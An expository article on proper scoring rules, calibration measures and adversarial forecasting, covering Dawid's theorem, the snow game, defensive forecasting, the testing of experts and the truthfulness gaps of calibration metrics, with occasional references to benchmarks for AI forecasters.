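# Honest probability reports in environments that adapt to them

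## What an honest probability report is and how it is scored

A probability report is a number that a person or computer system assigns to an uncertain event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a 5% chance that a patient develops sepsis, or a 90% chance that an answer is correct. Meteorologists have routinely issued these reports for decades, and doctors, bookmakers, election analysts and AI language models produce them too. Because an event either happens or doesn't, a single outcome can't show whether 70% was the right probability. People instead judge a long record of reports, usually with a numerical score, which they use to decide which forecaster to trust or how to train the next version of a model.

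This works well as long as nobody reacts to the reports, but people often do. Bettors pick out the odds that look wrong, nurses treat the patients an alarm has flagged, and people who build tests for AI models keep the questions that earlier models got wrong. Someone who states exactly what they believe can then score badly, and in some cases no number would still be true once stated.

The *reporter* is the person or AI system that states a probability and receives the score. The *environment* is whoever or whatever decides which questions come up, how they turn out and which ones count toward the score.

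### Truthful reports

A report is truthful when it equals the probability that the reporter assigns to the event given everything the reporter knows. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the truthful forecaster for a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes as one that states, at each step, the probability of the next outcome given all the outcomes so far. A truthful report can still be inaccurate if the reporter is badly informed.

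"Everything it knows" includes the fact that the question was asked, which can itself be evidence. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a question that someone might have posed in 2021: will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100? Researchers testing a model in 2025 might well pick this question because they already know the answer. But she would have turned 100 only in 2026, so a "yes" could not have been known by 2025. A model that knows the date of its test can therefore infer from the question's inclusion that the answer is "no", and its truthful report is close to zero whatever the life tables suggested in 2021. Where an announcement can influence the event, the reporter's knowledge also includes what it is about to say.

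### Calibration and calibration error

A record is calibrated when stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. If r is the report and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, calibration means that E[y | r = v] = v for every value v that the reporter uses (notation slightly adapted from Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*).

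Real records fall short of this. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) printed an early check on 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed 7% of the time when the forecast was below 20%, 29% of the time when it was between 40% and 59%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the stated probabilities were much too high.

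To boil such a table down to one number, statisticians sort the reports into bins (say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and compute

calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |fₖ − rₖ|

where n is the number of reports, nₖ the number in bin k, fₖ the fraction of events in that bin that happened, and rₖ the average report in it. The usual name is expected calibration error.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) identifies two problems with measured calibration error, sampling error and bins that conceal opposite errors. A reporter who correctly says 50% for each of four coin tosses will, on average, show a calibration error of about 0.19 by chance alone, and over a hundred tosses the average is still about 0.04. To see how a bin can conceal errors, suppose that events given 62% happen 72% of the time, that equally many events given 78% happen 68% of the time, and that one bin holds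 both. The bin's average report and its frequency are both 70%, so it shows no calibration error. The result also depends on the number of bins, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out.

Gopalan and Hu object that, without bins, the measure can jump after a trivial change in the reports. Suppose it rains every other day and the forecaster always says 50%. The error is zero. If the forecaster instead says 50.001% on wet days and 49.999% on dry ones, the measure compares the first number with a rain frequency of 100% and the second with a frequency of 0%, so the error rises to almost 0.5.

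### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The forecaster who says 50% every day in that town is calibrated but nearly useless. Calibration is therefore not enough to grade a forecaster, and the usual remedy is to score each report against its own outcome.

Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to practice what he called "hedging" or "playing the system", meaning the choice of a forecast for its effect on the grade. His score, in the form now common for yes-or-no events, is the squared difference (r − y)². Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself summed over "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

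Suppose the reporter believes that the event has probability p and states r. With probability p the penalty is (1 − r)², and otherwise it is r². The expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not contain r, so the reporter cannot change it. The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. For example, a reporter who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%. A score with this property is *strictly proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to a 1952 article by the statistician I. J. Good.

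Some scores that look sensible do not reward honest reports. Under the distance |r − y|, for example, someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so the score encourages exaggeration.

The logarithmic score, which Good proposed, is also strictly proper. As a penalty, it is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. The expected penalty, −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), is smallest when p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which means r = p. In practice, the logarithmic score differs from the Brier score in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If a reporter says 99% and the event does not happen, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the logarithmic penalty is about 4.6. If the reporter says 100%, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

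Both derivations hold p fixed while r varies. If the report can change the probability of the event, p depends on r and the proofs no longer hold. Properness also concerns only the expected score. A reporter who mainly wants to come first in a contest has other incentives. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who, facing a 50/50 election, bets everything on one candidate and answers all related questions as if that candidate will win. This fails completely half the time, but it gives a much better chance of finishing first than calibrated answers do.

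### Bad calibration and hard questions

A poor Brier score can mean that the reporter's numbers are off, or that the outcomes were hard to tell apart in advance. A standard piece of algebra separates the two. Group together all rounds with the same report r, and let f be the fraction of events in that group that happened. For each round write

y − r = (y − f) + (f − r).

Square both sides and average over the group. The cross term disappears, because y − f averages zero within the group. What remains, averaged over all groups, is

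Brier score = average of (f − r)² + average of (y − f)².

The average of (f − r)² is the calibration part, which measures how far the stated numbers lie from the frequencies. The average of (y − f)² is the refinement part, which measures how mixed the outcomes are among events that received the same number. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates the split with the alternating rain.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
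|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The forecaster in the bottom row perfectly separates the days when the event happens from the days when it doesn't, but gives probabilities too close to 50%. Relabeling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0% would make the forecast perfect, whereas no relabeling would improve a constant 50% forecast. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove a version of the split for every proper scoring rule, not just squared error.

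When two reporters face different questions, the one whose probabilities are less accurate can get the better total score. Suppose one reporter says 50% for each of a hundred fair coin tosses. The Brier score is about 0.25, and on average nearly all of it is refinement. Another reporter says 60% for events that happen 95% of the time and gets a better score, 0.17, even though 0.1225 of it is calibration error. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly treat scores as directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations.

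Benchmark designers try to correct for this. ForecastBench, which tests AI models on questions about future events, used a difficulty-adjusted Brier score as its official metric until March 2026. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the adjustment subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty and adds back the average difficulty. The leaderboard then switched to a rescaled version of this score.

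A large refinement part may reflect chancy events or a reporter who knows too little, and the score alone is not enough to determine which. The constant 50% forecaster, for example, knew too little, having missed the pattern that made the questions easy.

### The order of moves

How much damage an environment can do depends mainly on when it acts. A round of forecasting goes like this:

1. Someone picks a question.
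2. The reporter states a probability.
3. The event happens or fails to happen.
4. Someone decides whether the round counts.

An environment that responds only to *past reports* acts before step 2, so the current report cannot influence it in that round. For example, an examiner might review a student's record and switch to the topics where the student has been least certain, or a rival might read last week's forecasts of his behavior and change his habits this week.

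An environment that responds to the *current report* acts between steps 2 and 3. For example, a published forecast of a bank run can start the run. An adversary with full control of the outcome can prevent the event whenever the report is above 50% and cause it otherwise.

In *selection on outcomes*, the environment makes its selection at step 4, or picks the questions at the start using information about their answers that the reporter lacked. Public blame often works this way. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public (the scientists won their case in 2015). *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses the case to introduce a simulation with 10,000 random quantities. It compares a forecaster who knew the true average behind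 each quantity with an "extremist" who added 2.5 to each of those averages. Over all the cases, the good forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over only the largest 5% or so of the outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12. Grouping cases by the forecast doesn't cause this problem, because a forecaster who makes the best use of the available information is right on average within every such group.

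Selection can distort scores even when nobody looks at the outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds, includes a toy model of choosing worlds by the true probability of the event. If the average probability is 20% and the forecaster knows nothing else, the best report is 20%. If the designers then pick worlds so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecaster who says 20% gets an average penalty 0.17 higher than someone who knew each probability. For a forecaster who always says 50%, the average penalty is only 0.08 higher. The distortion was slight for the AI models in the benchmark itself, where undoing the selection changed their average excess score from 0.141 to 0.143.

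### Why past reports alone cannot spoil calibration

The main result on environments that learn from earlier rounds is in Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Dawid considered a forecaster who states each day the probability of rain tomorrow, calculating every report from one fixed probability model and everything learned so far. A tester chooses the days on which to compare forecasts with weather. The tester may choose day by day, using all past weather and every forecast up to and including the one for the day in question, but must choose before seeing whether it rains. Dawid proved that if the number of chosen days grows without limit, the difference between the fraction of those days with rain and the average forecast for them converges to zero, with probability one under the forecaster's model.

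This holds because an honest report has an expected error of zero, where the error is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day) minus the report. After a 30% forecast, rain gives an error of +0.7 and a dry day gives −0.3. If 30% is the probability of rain given all that came before, the expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The same is true on every round, whatever the history. The tester decides before the outcome whether to include a round, which multiplies its error by 1 or 0, so its expected contribution is zero either way. The running total of errors is a martingale, like the winnings of a gambler who makes only fair bets and can't gain an edge by choosing when to bet.

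The total error does move away from zero, but slowly. Errors from different rounds are uncorrelated, because a later error averages zero whatever the earlier one was, so their variances add. Each variance is at most 1/4, the value for a 50% event. After n test rounds, the average error has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is 5 percentage points after 100 rounds and half a point after 10,000. Dawid proves the stronger result that the average error itself converges to zero. He divides each error by the number of test rounds so far, bounds the sum of the resulting variances by π²/24, and applies the martingale convergence theorem.

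If the tester picks the days with forecasts near 30%, the theorem yields ordinary calibration. Other choices give stricter tests. In the town with alternating rain, a tester who picks the odd-numbered days finds that it rained on all of them, though the forecaster always said 50%. That forecaster was calibrated overall, but 50% was not the probability of rain given the past. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, shows that any two sequences of forecasts that pass all such tests must agree in the long run, relative to the information they take into account.

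The theorem no longer holds if the tester can see the outcomes before choosing which days to count. The tester could then pick only the dry days, and the frequency of rain on those days would be zero whatever the forecasts were.

The theorem also allows the event to change from day to day, as long as its definition is settled in time, so it covers an examiner who chooses each question after studying the reporter's record. Such an examiner cannot make a truthful, correctly informed reporter miscalibrated in the long run, provided that the report takes account of what the choice of question reveals. The examiner can still worsen the total score by choosing less predictable events. Moving from events with a 95% chance to events with a 50% chance raises the expected Brier penalty from 0.0475 to 0.25 per question, and the entire increase is in the refinement part.

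The qualifier "correctly informed" matters because the probability in the theorem is the forecaster's own. Dawid found this troubling. Suppose a forecaster gives a median for each day's temperature, a value the forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to be above or below, and over many days 80% of the temperatures are above it. Under the forecaster's model, this result had almost zero probability, but nothing in the model allows the forecaster to conclude that the model is wrong. Dawid thought the forecaster should revise or replace the model anyway, even though this would break the rules of consistent belief. The statistician Joseph Kadane was less alarmed. In a printed comment on the article, he argued that consistency is a mild demand, since even a person who is certain of rain on every odd day and none on any even day meets it, and nobody should expect that person to be calibrated.

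The guarantee carries over to the real world if the true process is among those the forecaster considers possible and the data suffice to identify it. The forecasts then approach the true probabilities and so become calibrated. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) proves a weighted form of calibration that holds on every sequence of outcomes, but only for one idealized predictor. For ordinary reporters, the theorem behind the guarantee is more useful as the basis of a statistical test, since a lasting gap between reported probabilities and observed frequencies on rounds picked in advance is evidence against the reporter's model.

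A reporter can in principle build a correct model of an examiner who studies its past answers, but there may be no correct model when the probability of the event depends on the current report. Oakes (1985) shows this in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* with an example in which the chance of rain depends on the forecast and always differs from it.

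## An adversary who sees each forecast before the outcome is set

In Oakes's example, the chance of rain depends on the forecast r. It is r + 0.5 if r is at most 50%, and 1 − r if r is higher. No forecast equals the resulting chance of rain, but some come close. After a forecast of 51%, for example, the chance is 49%. Dawid, commenting on Oakes's note in 1985, gave a harsher version in which the forecast determines the outcome. Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, presents this version with snow, which falls exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument back at least to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963.

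### The snow game

Suppose a forecaster uses a standard formula to estimate the chance of snow from the record so far: (snowy days + 1) / (all days + 2). The adversary sees each forecast and then decides whether it snows.

| Day | Forecast | Weather | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | no snow | 0.50 |
| 2 | 33% | snow | 0.67 |
| 3 | 50% | no snow | 0.50 |
| 4 | 40% | snow | 0.60 |
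| 5 | 50% | no snow | 0.50 |
| 6 | 43% | snow | 0.57 |

It snowed on half the days, fairly close to the average forecast of 44%, but it never snowed after a forecast of 50% and always snowed after a lower one.

Any other rule would fail in the same way. The adversary makes it snow when the forecast is below 50% and keeps the day dry otherwise, so the error is always at least 0.5 and the Brier penalty is at least 0.25 every day. A forecaster who always says 50% gets exactly 0.25. It never snows for this forecaster, so 0% looks like the perfect forecast in hindsight, although it would have made it snow.

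A forecaster who knows the adversary's rule can't give a truthful report either. If g(r) is the chance of snow after the forecaster announces r, a truthful report needs g(r) = r. But g(r) is 1 when r is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the equation has no solution. The forecaster can still have a perfectly accurate belief about tomorrow. For example, a forecaster who has decided to announce 30% can be certain of snow, but announcing that certainty would prevent the snow.

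A forecaster who doesn't know the adversary's rule can sincerely report a belief each day, and Dawid proved in 1982 that such a forecaster should expect to be calibrated. The snow game doesn't contradict this theorem, because the theorem holds with probability one *under the forecaster's own model*. Each day the adversary picks an outcome to which the forecaster gave a probability of at most one half, so the model gives the weather of the first n days a probability of at most (1/2)ⁿ, which is less than one in a million after 20 days. Vovk and Shafer make the same point with a gambler who knows the adversary's rule and can double their capital every day by betting at the forecaster's odds.

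The philosopher Belot shows that such failures are in one sense the normal case. He sets a weak standard, which requires the average forecast to match the frequency of snow in the long run, both on days with forecasts of 50% or more and on days with lower forecasts. He proves that, for any deterministic forecasting rule, the endless weather records on which the rule meets this standard form a "meagre" set, which in topology means a negligible one. His proof uses a game in which two players take turns extending the weather record by as many days as they like. On every turn, the second player can apply the snow rule for long enough to push the average error in one of the two groups beyond 0.25, so the errors never settle to zero. Yet anyone who follows the usual rules of consistent belief must be certain of being calibrated. Belot thinks this should worry people who hold that rationality consists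 in following those rules.

Topology is a doubtful guide to what weather to expect, though. Applied to a forecaster who always says 50%, Belot's theorem implies that records with snow on half the days are topologically negligible too, but a fair coin produces such a record with probability one. Belot sees no special problem here for practicing statisticians.

### Hiding the forecast behind a random draw

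The adversary wins by reacting to the exact forecast. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can prevent this by drawing the forecast at random, provided that the adversary must choose the weather before seeing the draw. The forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, whatever the adversary does. An adversary who sees the drawn forecast before choosing the weather still wins.

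Suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each day to choose between 49% and 51%. The adversary may know about the coin but not how it landed, so it can't arrange snow for the 49% days and dry weather for the 51% days. Over many days, the frequency of snow must be nearly the same in both groups. If it is around 50%, both forecasts are right to within about a percentage point. If the adversary makes it snow on 70% of days, the forecaster notices and raises both numbers. Each day's forecast still misses by about half, but the long-run frequencies match the forecasts.

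*Calibration*, a survey by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a short proof for a fixed number of days. Suppose the forecaster must choose among 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. Suppose also, for now, that the adversary has to reveal a strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then work out the chance of snow each day and round it to the nearest permitted number, and the frequencies would match the forecasts apart from rounding and luck. In the real game the adversary reveals nothing. But by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who may randomize can guarantee as good an expected result without knowing the opponent's strategy as with knowing it. So some randomized strategy keeps the expected calibration error small against every adversary.

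The proof doesn't specify that strategy, and nobody could find it by going through the possibilities. With ten days and eleven permitted forecasts, the forecaster has 11^1023 deterministic plans to choose from, a number with more than a thousand digits.

The permitted numbers must also get closer together over time. If they always stay at least Δ apart, an adversary can make the calibration error return to Δ/4 or more infinitely often, according to V'yugin (2008), *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*. This adversary knows how likely the forecaster is to choose each number, but not which number will be drawn, and makes it snow unless the forecaster is more likely than not to name 50% or above. For someone who forecasts in whole percentages, Δ/4 is a quarter of a percentage point, so the limit hardly matters in practice.

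### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Researchers have since found procedures that anyone can run. In 2005, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced one family, called *defensive forecasting*, in which the forecaster chooses each probability to offset past errors.

*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) starts with a modest goal, that the average forecast should match the overall frequency of snow. The forecaster keeps a running total of the errors (outcome minus forecast), says 100% when the total is positive, and says 0% otherwise. After the first forecast, which is 0%, this amounts to forecasting yesterday's weather. After T days, the average forecast is within 1/T of the frequency of snow. Against the snow adversary, this forecaster says 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and so on, so every forecast is as wrong as possible even though the average forecast stays close to the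 frequency of snow.

Real calibration requires the errors to balance separately around 20%, around 50% and around every other number. For this, Perdomo and Recht use a rule that Vovk published in 2007. Each day the forecaster does the following:

1. List the past forecasts rᵢ and their errors eᵢ = yᵢ − rᵢ.
2. For a candidate number r, compute S(r) = Σᵢ k(r, rᵢ) eᵢ. The weight is k(r, rᵢ) = ½ min(r, rᵢ)² + ½ min(1 − r, 1 − rᵢ)² + 5/6, which is largest when r is equal to rᵢ. Roughly speaking, S(r) is positive if it has snowed too often after forecasts like r.
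3. If S(1) is zero or positive, announce 100%. If not, but S(0) is zero or negative, announce 0%.
4. Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Because S has no jumps, it equals zero somewhere in between. Find that point by repeatedly halving the interval, and announce it.

In every case the product (y − r) × S(r) is zero or negative, whether or not it snows. We can measure the accumulated error by A, where A² is the sum of k(rᵢ, rⱼ) eᵢ eⱼ over all pairs of days. A new day adds 2(y − r)S(r) + (y − r)² k(r, r) to A². The first term is never positive and the second is at most 4/3, so A² is at most 4T/3 after T days. The accumulated error so grows no faster than √T, and the error per day shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

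This argument requires no assumption about what determines the weather, and it holds even when the adversary sees the forecast first. If the opening forecast is 50%, the rule's first eight forecasts against the snow adversary are 50%, 0%, 100%, 2%, 84%, 30%, 64% and 37%. Each forecast still misses the outcome by at least 50 percentage points. But the forecasts approach 50% from both sides, because it snows after the low ones and stays dry after the high ones. The bound on A implies that their average distance from 50% over 10,000 days is at most about 2.3 percentage points.

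If every number has its own bin, this record still counts as badly calibrated, as in the earlier example of 50.001% and 49.999%. *Smooth calibration error* instead treats nearly equal forecasts as practically the same. It is the largest weighted sum of errors possible with weights that change gradually with the forecast. Defensive forecasting keeps this error small without randomness.

To be calibrated in the ordinary sense as well, the forecaster rounds at random before announcing. With a grid of 5-point steps, a forecaster whose rule gives 89% says 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2, which averages to 89%. The adversary may know the 89% but must not see the result of the random rounding. After rounding, numbers such as 49.9% and 50.1% nearly always become 50%, so the snowy and dry days are counted in the same bin.

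### How fast the error shrinks

Researchers compare methods by their total calibration error after T days, which is the calibration error defined earlier multiplied by T, with a separate bin for every number the forecaster uses. If there are m permitted numbers, rounding can add up to about T/m to the total. Luck adds about √(T/m) for each number, or √(mT) altogether. The best m is about T^(1/3), which gives a total of about T^(2/3). Zhang (2026) calls this the classical rate in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*. Ignoring constants, it comes to 10,000 over a million days, or an average of one percentage point per day.

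For more than two decades, the smallest error a forecaster can guarantee was known only to lie between √T and T^(2/3), where √T is the error an honest forecaster gets from fair coin tosses by luck alone. Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to T^0.528 in 2021. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024) proved that a forecaster can beat T^(2/3) by a small unspecified power of T. They also raised the lower bound to T^0.54389, using an adversary who doesn't look at the forecasts.

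Their proof turns forecasting into a board game on a row of cells, each representing a range of probabilities. A plus or minus sign in a cell represents an uncorrected error in one direction. The adversary picks an empty cell, which represents choosing today's chance of snow, and the forecaster puts a sign in it. The forecaster may also erase plus signs to the right of that cell and minus signs to the left. To see why erasing is allowed, suppose it has snowed too often after forecasts of 60%, and today's chance of snow is 40%. If the forecaster says 60% anyway, it will probably snow too rarely for that forecast, which cancels part of the earlier excess. The adversary tries to keep as many signs as possible on the board, and the forecaster can beat T^(2/3) if few enough signs remain. So in this construction the forecaster sometimes knows the right probability but announces a different one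 to offset past errors.

In July 2026 Zhang gave the first method below T^(2/3) whose running time is a fixed power of T, though it would still need more than 10^21 steps for a million days. In October Dai and Fishelson proved the first explicit exponent below 2/3, 0.662942288, in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). Over a million days, again ignoring constants, this lowers the total by about 5% compared with T^(2/3).

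| Measure | What a forecaster can guarantee | What an adversary can force |
|---|---|---|
| Total calibration error | about T^0.663 | about T^0.544 |
| Total squared calibration error (T times the calibration part of the Brier score) | about T^(1/3) | about T^0.086 |
| Smooth calibration error | about √T | about √T |

The figures for the squared error come from *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026), which also shows that a forecaster can do better when the environment is less hostile. If the weather consists of W stretches, each with a constant chance of snow, the paper's method keeps the total calibration error to about √(WT), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the forecaster doesn't know W.

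The two limits meet only for smooth calibration error. Ji and Gu (2026) proved the lower limit in November in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, with some proof ideas from OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. Fair coin tosses are not enough to force an error of √T here, because a forecaster can move its forecasts slightly away from 50% to cancel earlier bad luck. Ji and Gu's adversary makes this harder by tracking the running total of errors, S, and setting the chance of snow to ½ + S/(4c), where c = √T/3.

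After too much snow, the adversary makes snow more likely, so a forecaster who wants to bring the total down has to announce a number above this raised chance. After too little snow, the adversary makes snow less likely, and the forecaster has to go below the lowered chance. High forecasts then turn out too high and low forecasts too low, which raises the smooth calibration error. If the forecaster instead lets the total reach c in either direction, the adversary repeats the same weather every day from then on, and the total can never shrink.

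### A good record without any knowledge

A defensive forecaster needs no knowledge of meteorology, only a list of past forecasts and outcomes. As *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) points out, calibration alone therefore can't separate real expertise from uninformative procedures. Perdomo and Recht give an extreme example, in which the forecaster must name a value that the outcome will stay below, say, 90% of the time. A temperature forecaster could name an absurdly high value on nine days out of ten and an absurdly low one on the tenth, and would meet the 90% target exactly without ever looking at a thermometer. A good record doesn't prove honesty either, because a defensive forecaster announces whatever number balances the past errors and need not believe it.

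Stricter tests don't solve the problem. Vovk and Shafer prove that a randomizing forecaster can pass any given battery of statistical tests. Sandroni proved a similar result in 2003 for every test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has, say, a 95% chance of passing such a test, someone who knows nothing can also pass it with 95% probability, whatever the weather turns out to be. The reason is again the minimax theorem. A forecaster who knew the adversary's strategy could announce the probabilities it implies and do as well as an expert. The theorem then guarantees that some randomized strategy does equally well without knowing the adversary's strategy. Foster and Vohra add in their survey that keeping the test secret doesn't help, because a random choice among such tests is itself a test of the same kind.

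*A Category Test that Cannot be Manipulated* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2005) describes a test that avoids this problem. The expert submits a complete theory, which gives a probability for every possible course of the weather. For each theory, the tester chooses a set of infinite weather records that has probability one if the theory is true but is meagre in Belot's sense. The expert passes if the actual weather record is in the set.

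A bluffer might still pick a theory at random. To defeat this strategy, Dekel and Feinberg use a Lusin set, an uncountable collection of records that shares at most countably many members with any meagre set. They remove its members from every theory's set, except records to which the theory gives a positive probability. A bluffer's mixture of theories can give positive probability to only countably many records, so the bluffer is certain to fail on all the other records in the Lusin set.

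This result shows what is possible in principle, but nobody could use it to vet a weather service. The proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. The test is guaranteed to fail bluffers only on certain weather records, and the actual weather may not match any of them. The test also uses forecasts the expert would have made had the weather been different. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that bluffers can again pass if the test uses only forecasts the expert actually made and must fail a bad forecaster within a finite time.

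Limited computing power is a more practical obstacle for uninformed forecasters. In a test by Fortnow and Vohra, the data can contain a large number followed by its factors, and a forecaster fails if they don't give a correct factorization a high probability when it appears. To pass without knowing the truth, a forecaster would have to be able to factor large numbers, which is much harder than running the test. Comparing experts also helps. Al-Najjar and Weinstein showed that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, provided one of them is. Olszewski and Sandroni found that if none of the experts knows the truth, they can all produce false forecasts that pass.

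Foster and Hart propose a simpler remedy: judging experts by the Brier score. Anyone can drive the score's calibration part toward zero, but lowering the refinement part requires sorting days into groups with different weather. Suppose the first wet day of a spell is followed by more rain 90% of the time, and the second by a dry day 90% of the time. A forecaster who notices this pattern can separate days that follow a first wet day from days that follow a second. The refinement part within each group is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss.

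Foster and Hart also show that an outsider can easily repair an expert's calibration. The outsider looks up the earlier days on which the expert gave the same number as today, and announces the frequency of rain on those days. If it rained on 40% of the days when the expert said 70%, the outsider says 40%. In the long run, the outsider's Brier score is lower than the expert's by at least the calibration part of the expert's score, even when an adversary controls the weather. Foster and Hart call this *calibeating*. An expert with poor calibration but good sorting is therefore still useful, because others can correct the numbers.

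In the snow game, however, the Brier score doesn't reward expertise. A forecaster who understands the adversary perfectly still gets a penalty of at least 0.25 a day, no better than someone who says 50% out of ignorance. An outsider whose forecasts the adversary ignores can do far better. If the expert says 50% every day, it never snows, so the calibeating outsider soon says 0% and is right every time.

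## An examiner whose score or next question depends on earlier reports

In the snow game, the adversary used each forecast to choose the weather. A truthful reporter can also score badly when the outcomes don't depend on the reports, because calibration error is computed over the whole record. An early error stays in the record, but a later report can cancel it.

### Canceling an old error with a known outcome

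Haghtalab and colleagues show this with a sequence of three-round blocks. In each block, the first outcome is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. The reporter knows the pattern, so the truthful reports are 50%, 0% and 100%.

Over 300 rounds there are 100 coin tosses, and the number of 1s differs from 50 by about 4 on average. The truthful reporter therefore expects a total calibration error of about 4 from chance alone. For T rounds, the expected error is about 0.23√T.

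A strategic reporter can avoid this penalty:

1. Say 50% for the coin toss.
2. If the toss gives 1, say 50% again in the second round, although the outcome is certain to be 0. Then say 100% in the third.
3. If the toss gives 0, say 0% in the second round. Then say 50% in the third, although the outcome is certain to be 1.

Each block now contributes one 1 and one 0 to the rounds with a 50% report, so the calibration error is zero however the coins land. The *truthfulness gap* is the difference between a truthful reporter's expected penalty and the lowest expected penalty any strategy could achieve. Here it is about 4. Under the Brier score, the false 50% report adds 0.25 to the penalty in every block, which raises the expected total from 25 for truthful reporting to 50.

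The gap is much larger if the coins have slightly different biases, say 50.1%, 50.2% and so on, all between 25% and 75%. The truthful reporter then uses each of these numbers only once. Each outcome is 0 or 1, so it differs from the reported number by at least 0.25. With a separate bin for every number, the total error over 300 rounds is therefore at least 25. The strategic reporter says 50% for every coin and cancels the errors as before, so the total error is still zero.

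The trick is easy when the reporter knows the outcomes, but it is also possible without knowing them. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that for T independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the truthful reporter's smooth calibration error grows like √T, while another strategy keeps it to a power of log T. Suppose the events are 10,000 fair coin tosses, and the first 5,000 give 35 more heads than expected, which is a typical excess. The reporter switches from 50% to 52%. Because the coin is still fair, the excess of heads over the reported total shrinks by 0.02 per toss on average and disappears after about 1,750 more tosses. The reporter then repeats the process with the remaining tosses.

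Smooth calibration error treats 50% and 52% as nearly the same number, so the two opposite errors of 35 nearly cancel and leave a penalty of at most 0.02 × 35 = 0.7. Someone who says 50% throughout can expect a penalty of about 40. The lie is also hard to spot in the Brier score, where it adds roughly 0.7 to a total of 2,500.

### Hiding what the reporter knows

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) had already called short-run calibration "an inducement to hedge forecasts". He was concerned that a forecaster could do better by ignoring specific evidence and reporting the frequency in a larger group, which is easier to predict.

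*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the reporter makes all the reports before seeing any outcome, so there are no old errors to cancel. For instance, a doctor might have 100 patients whose risks are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the doctor knows each patient's risk and reports it, every number appears only once, and the calibration error is about 0.48. If the doctor says 50% for everyone, the error is about 0.04. Wider bins shrink the difference but don't remove it, because each bin holds fewer patients than the whole group, so luck affects each bin more.

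Hartline and colleagues prove that replacing every report with the average report never increases calibration error, whatever the outcomes. Their proof covers ordinary, smooth and several other kinds of calibration error.

Haghtalab and colleagues found a truthfulness gap in nearly all the measures in use. The table gives the order of magnitude of each penalty over T rounds, in an example chosen to produce a large gap.

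| Measure | What it adds up | Truthful reporter | Strategic reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Errors at each stated number separately | T | 0 |
| Maximum swap regret | Loss avoidable by replacing each stated number with a better one | T | 0 |
| Smooth calibration error | Errors with weights that change gradually | √T | 0 |
| Distance from calibration | Smallest change to the reports that would calibrate the record | √T | 0 |
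| Interval calibration error | Errors in the most favorable bins, plus a charge for wide bins | √T | 0 |
| Laplace-kernel calibration error | Errors with another family of gradual weights | √T | 0 |
| U-calibration error | Loss avoidable by giving one fixed number throughout, under the worst proper score | √T | at most a constant |

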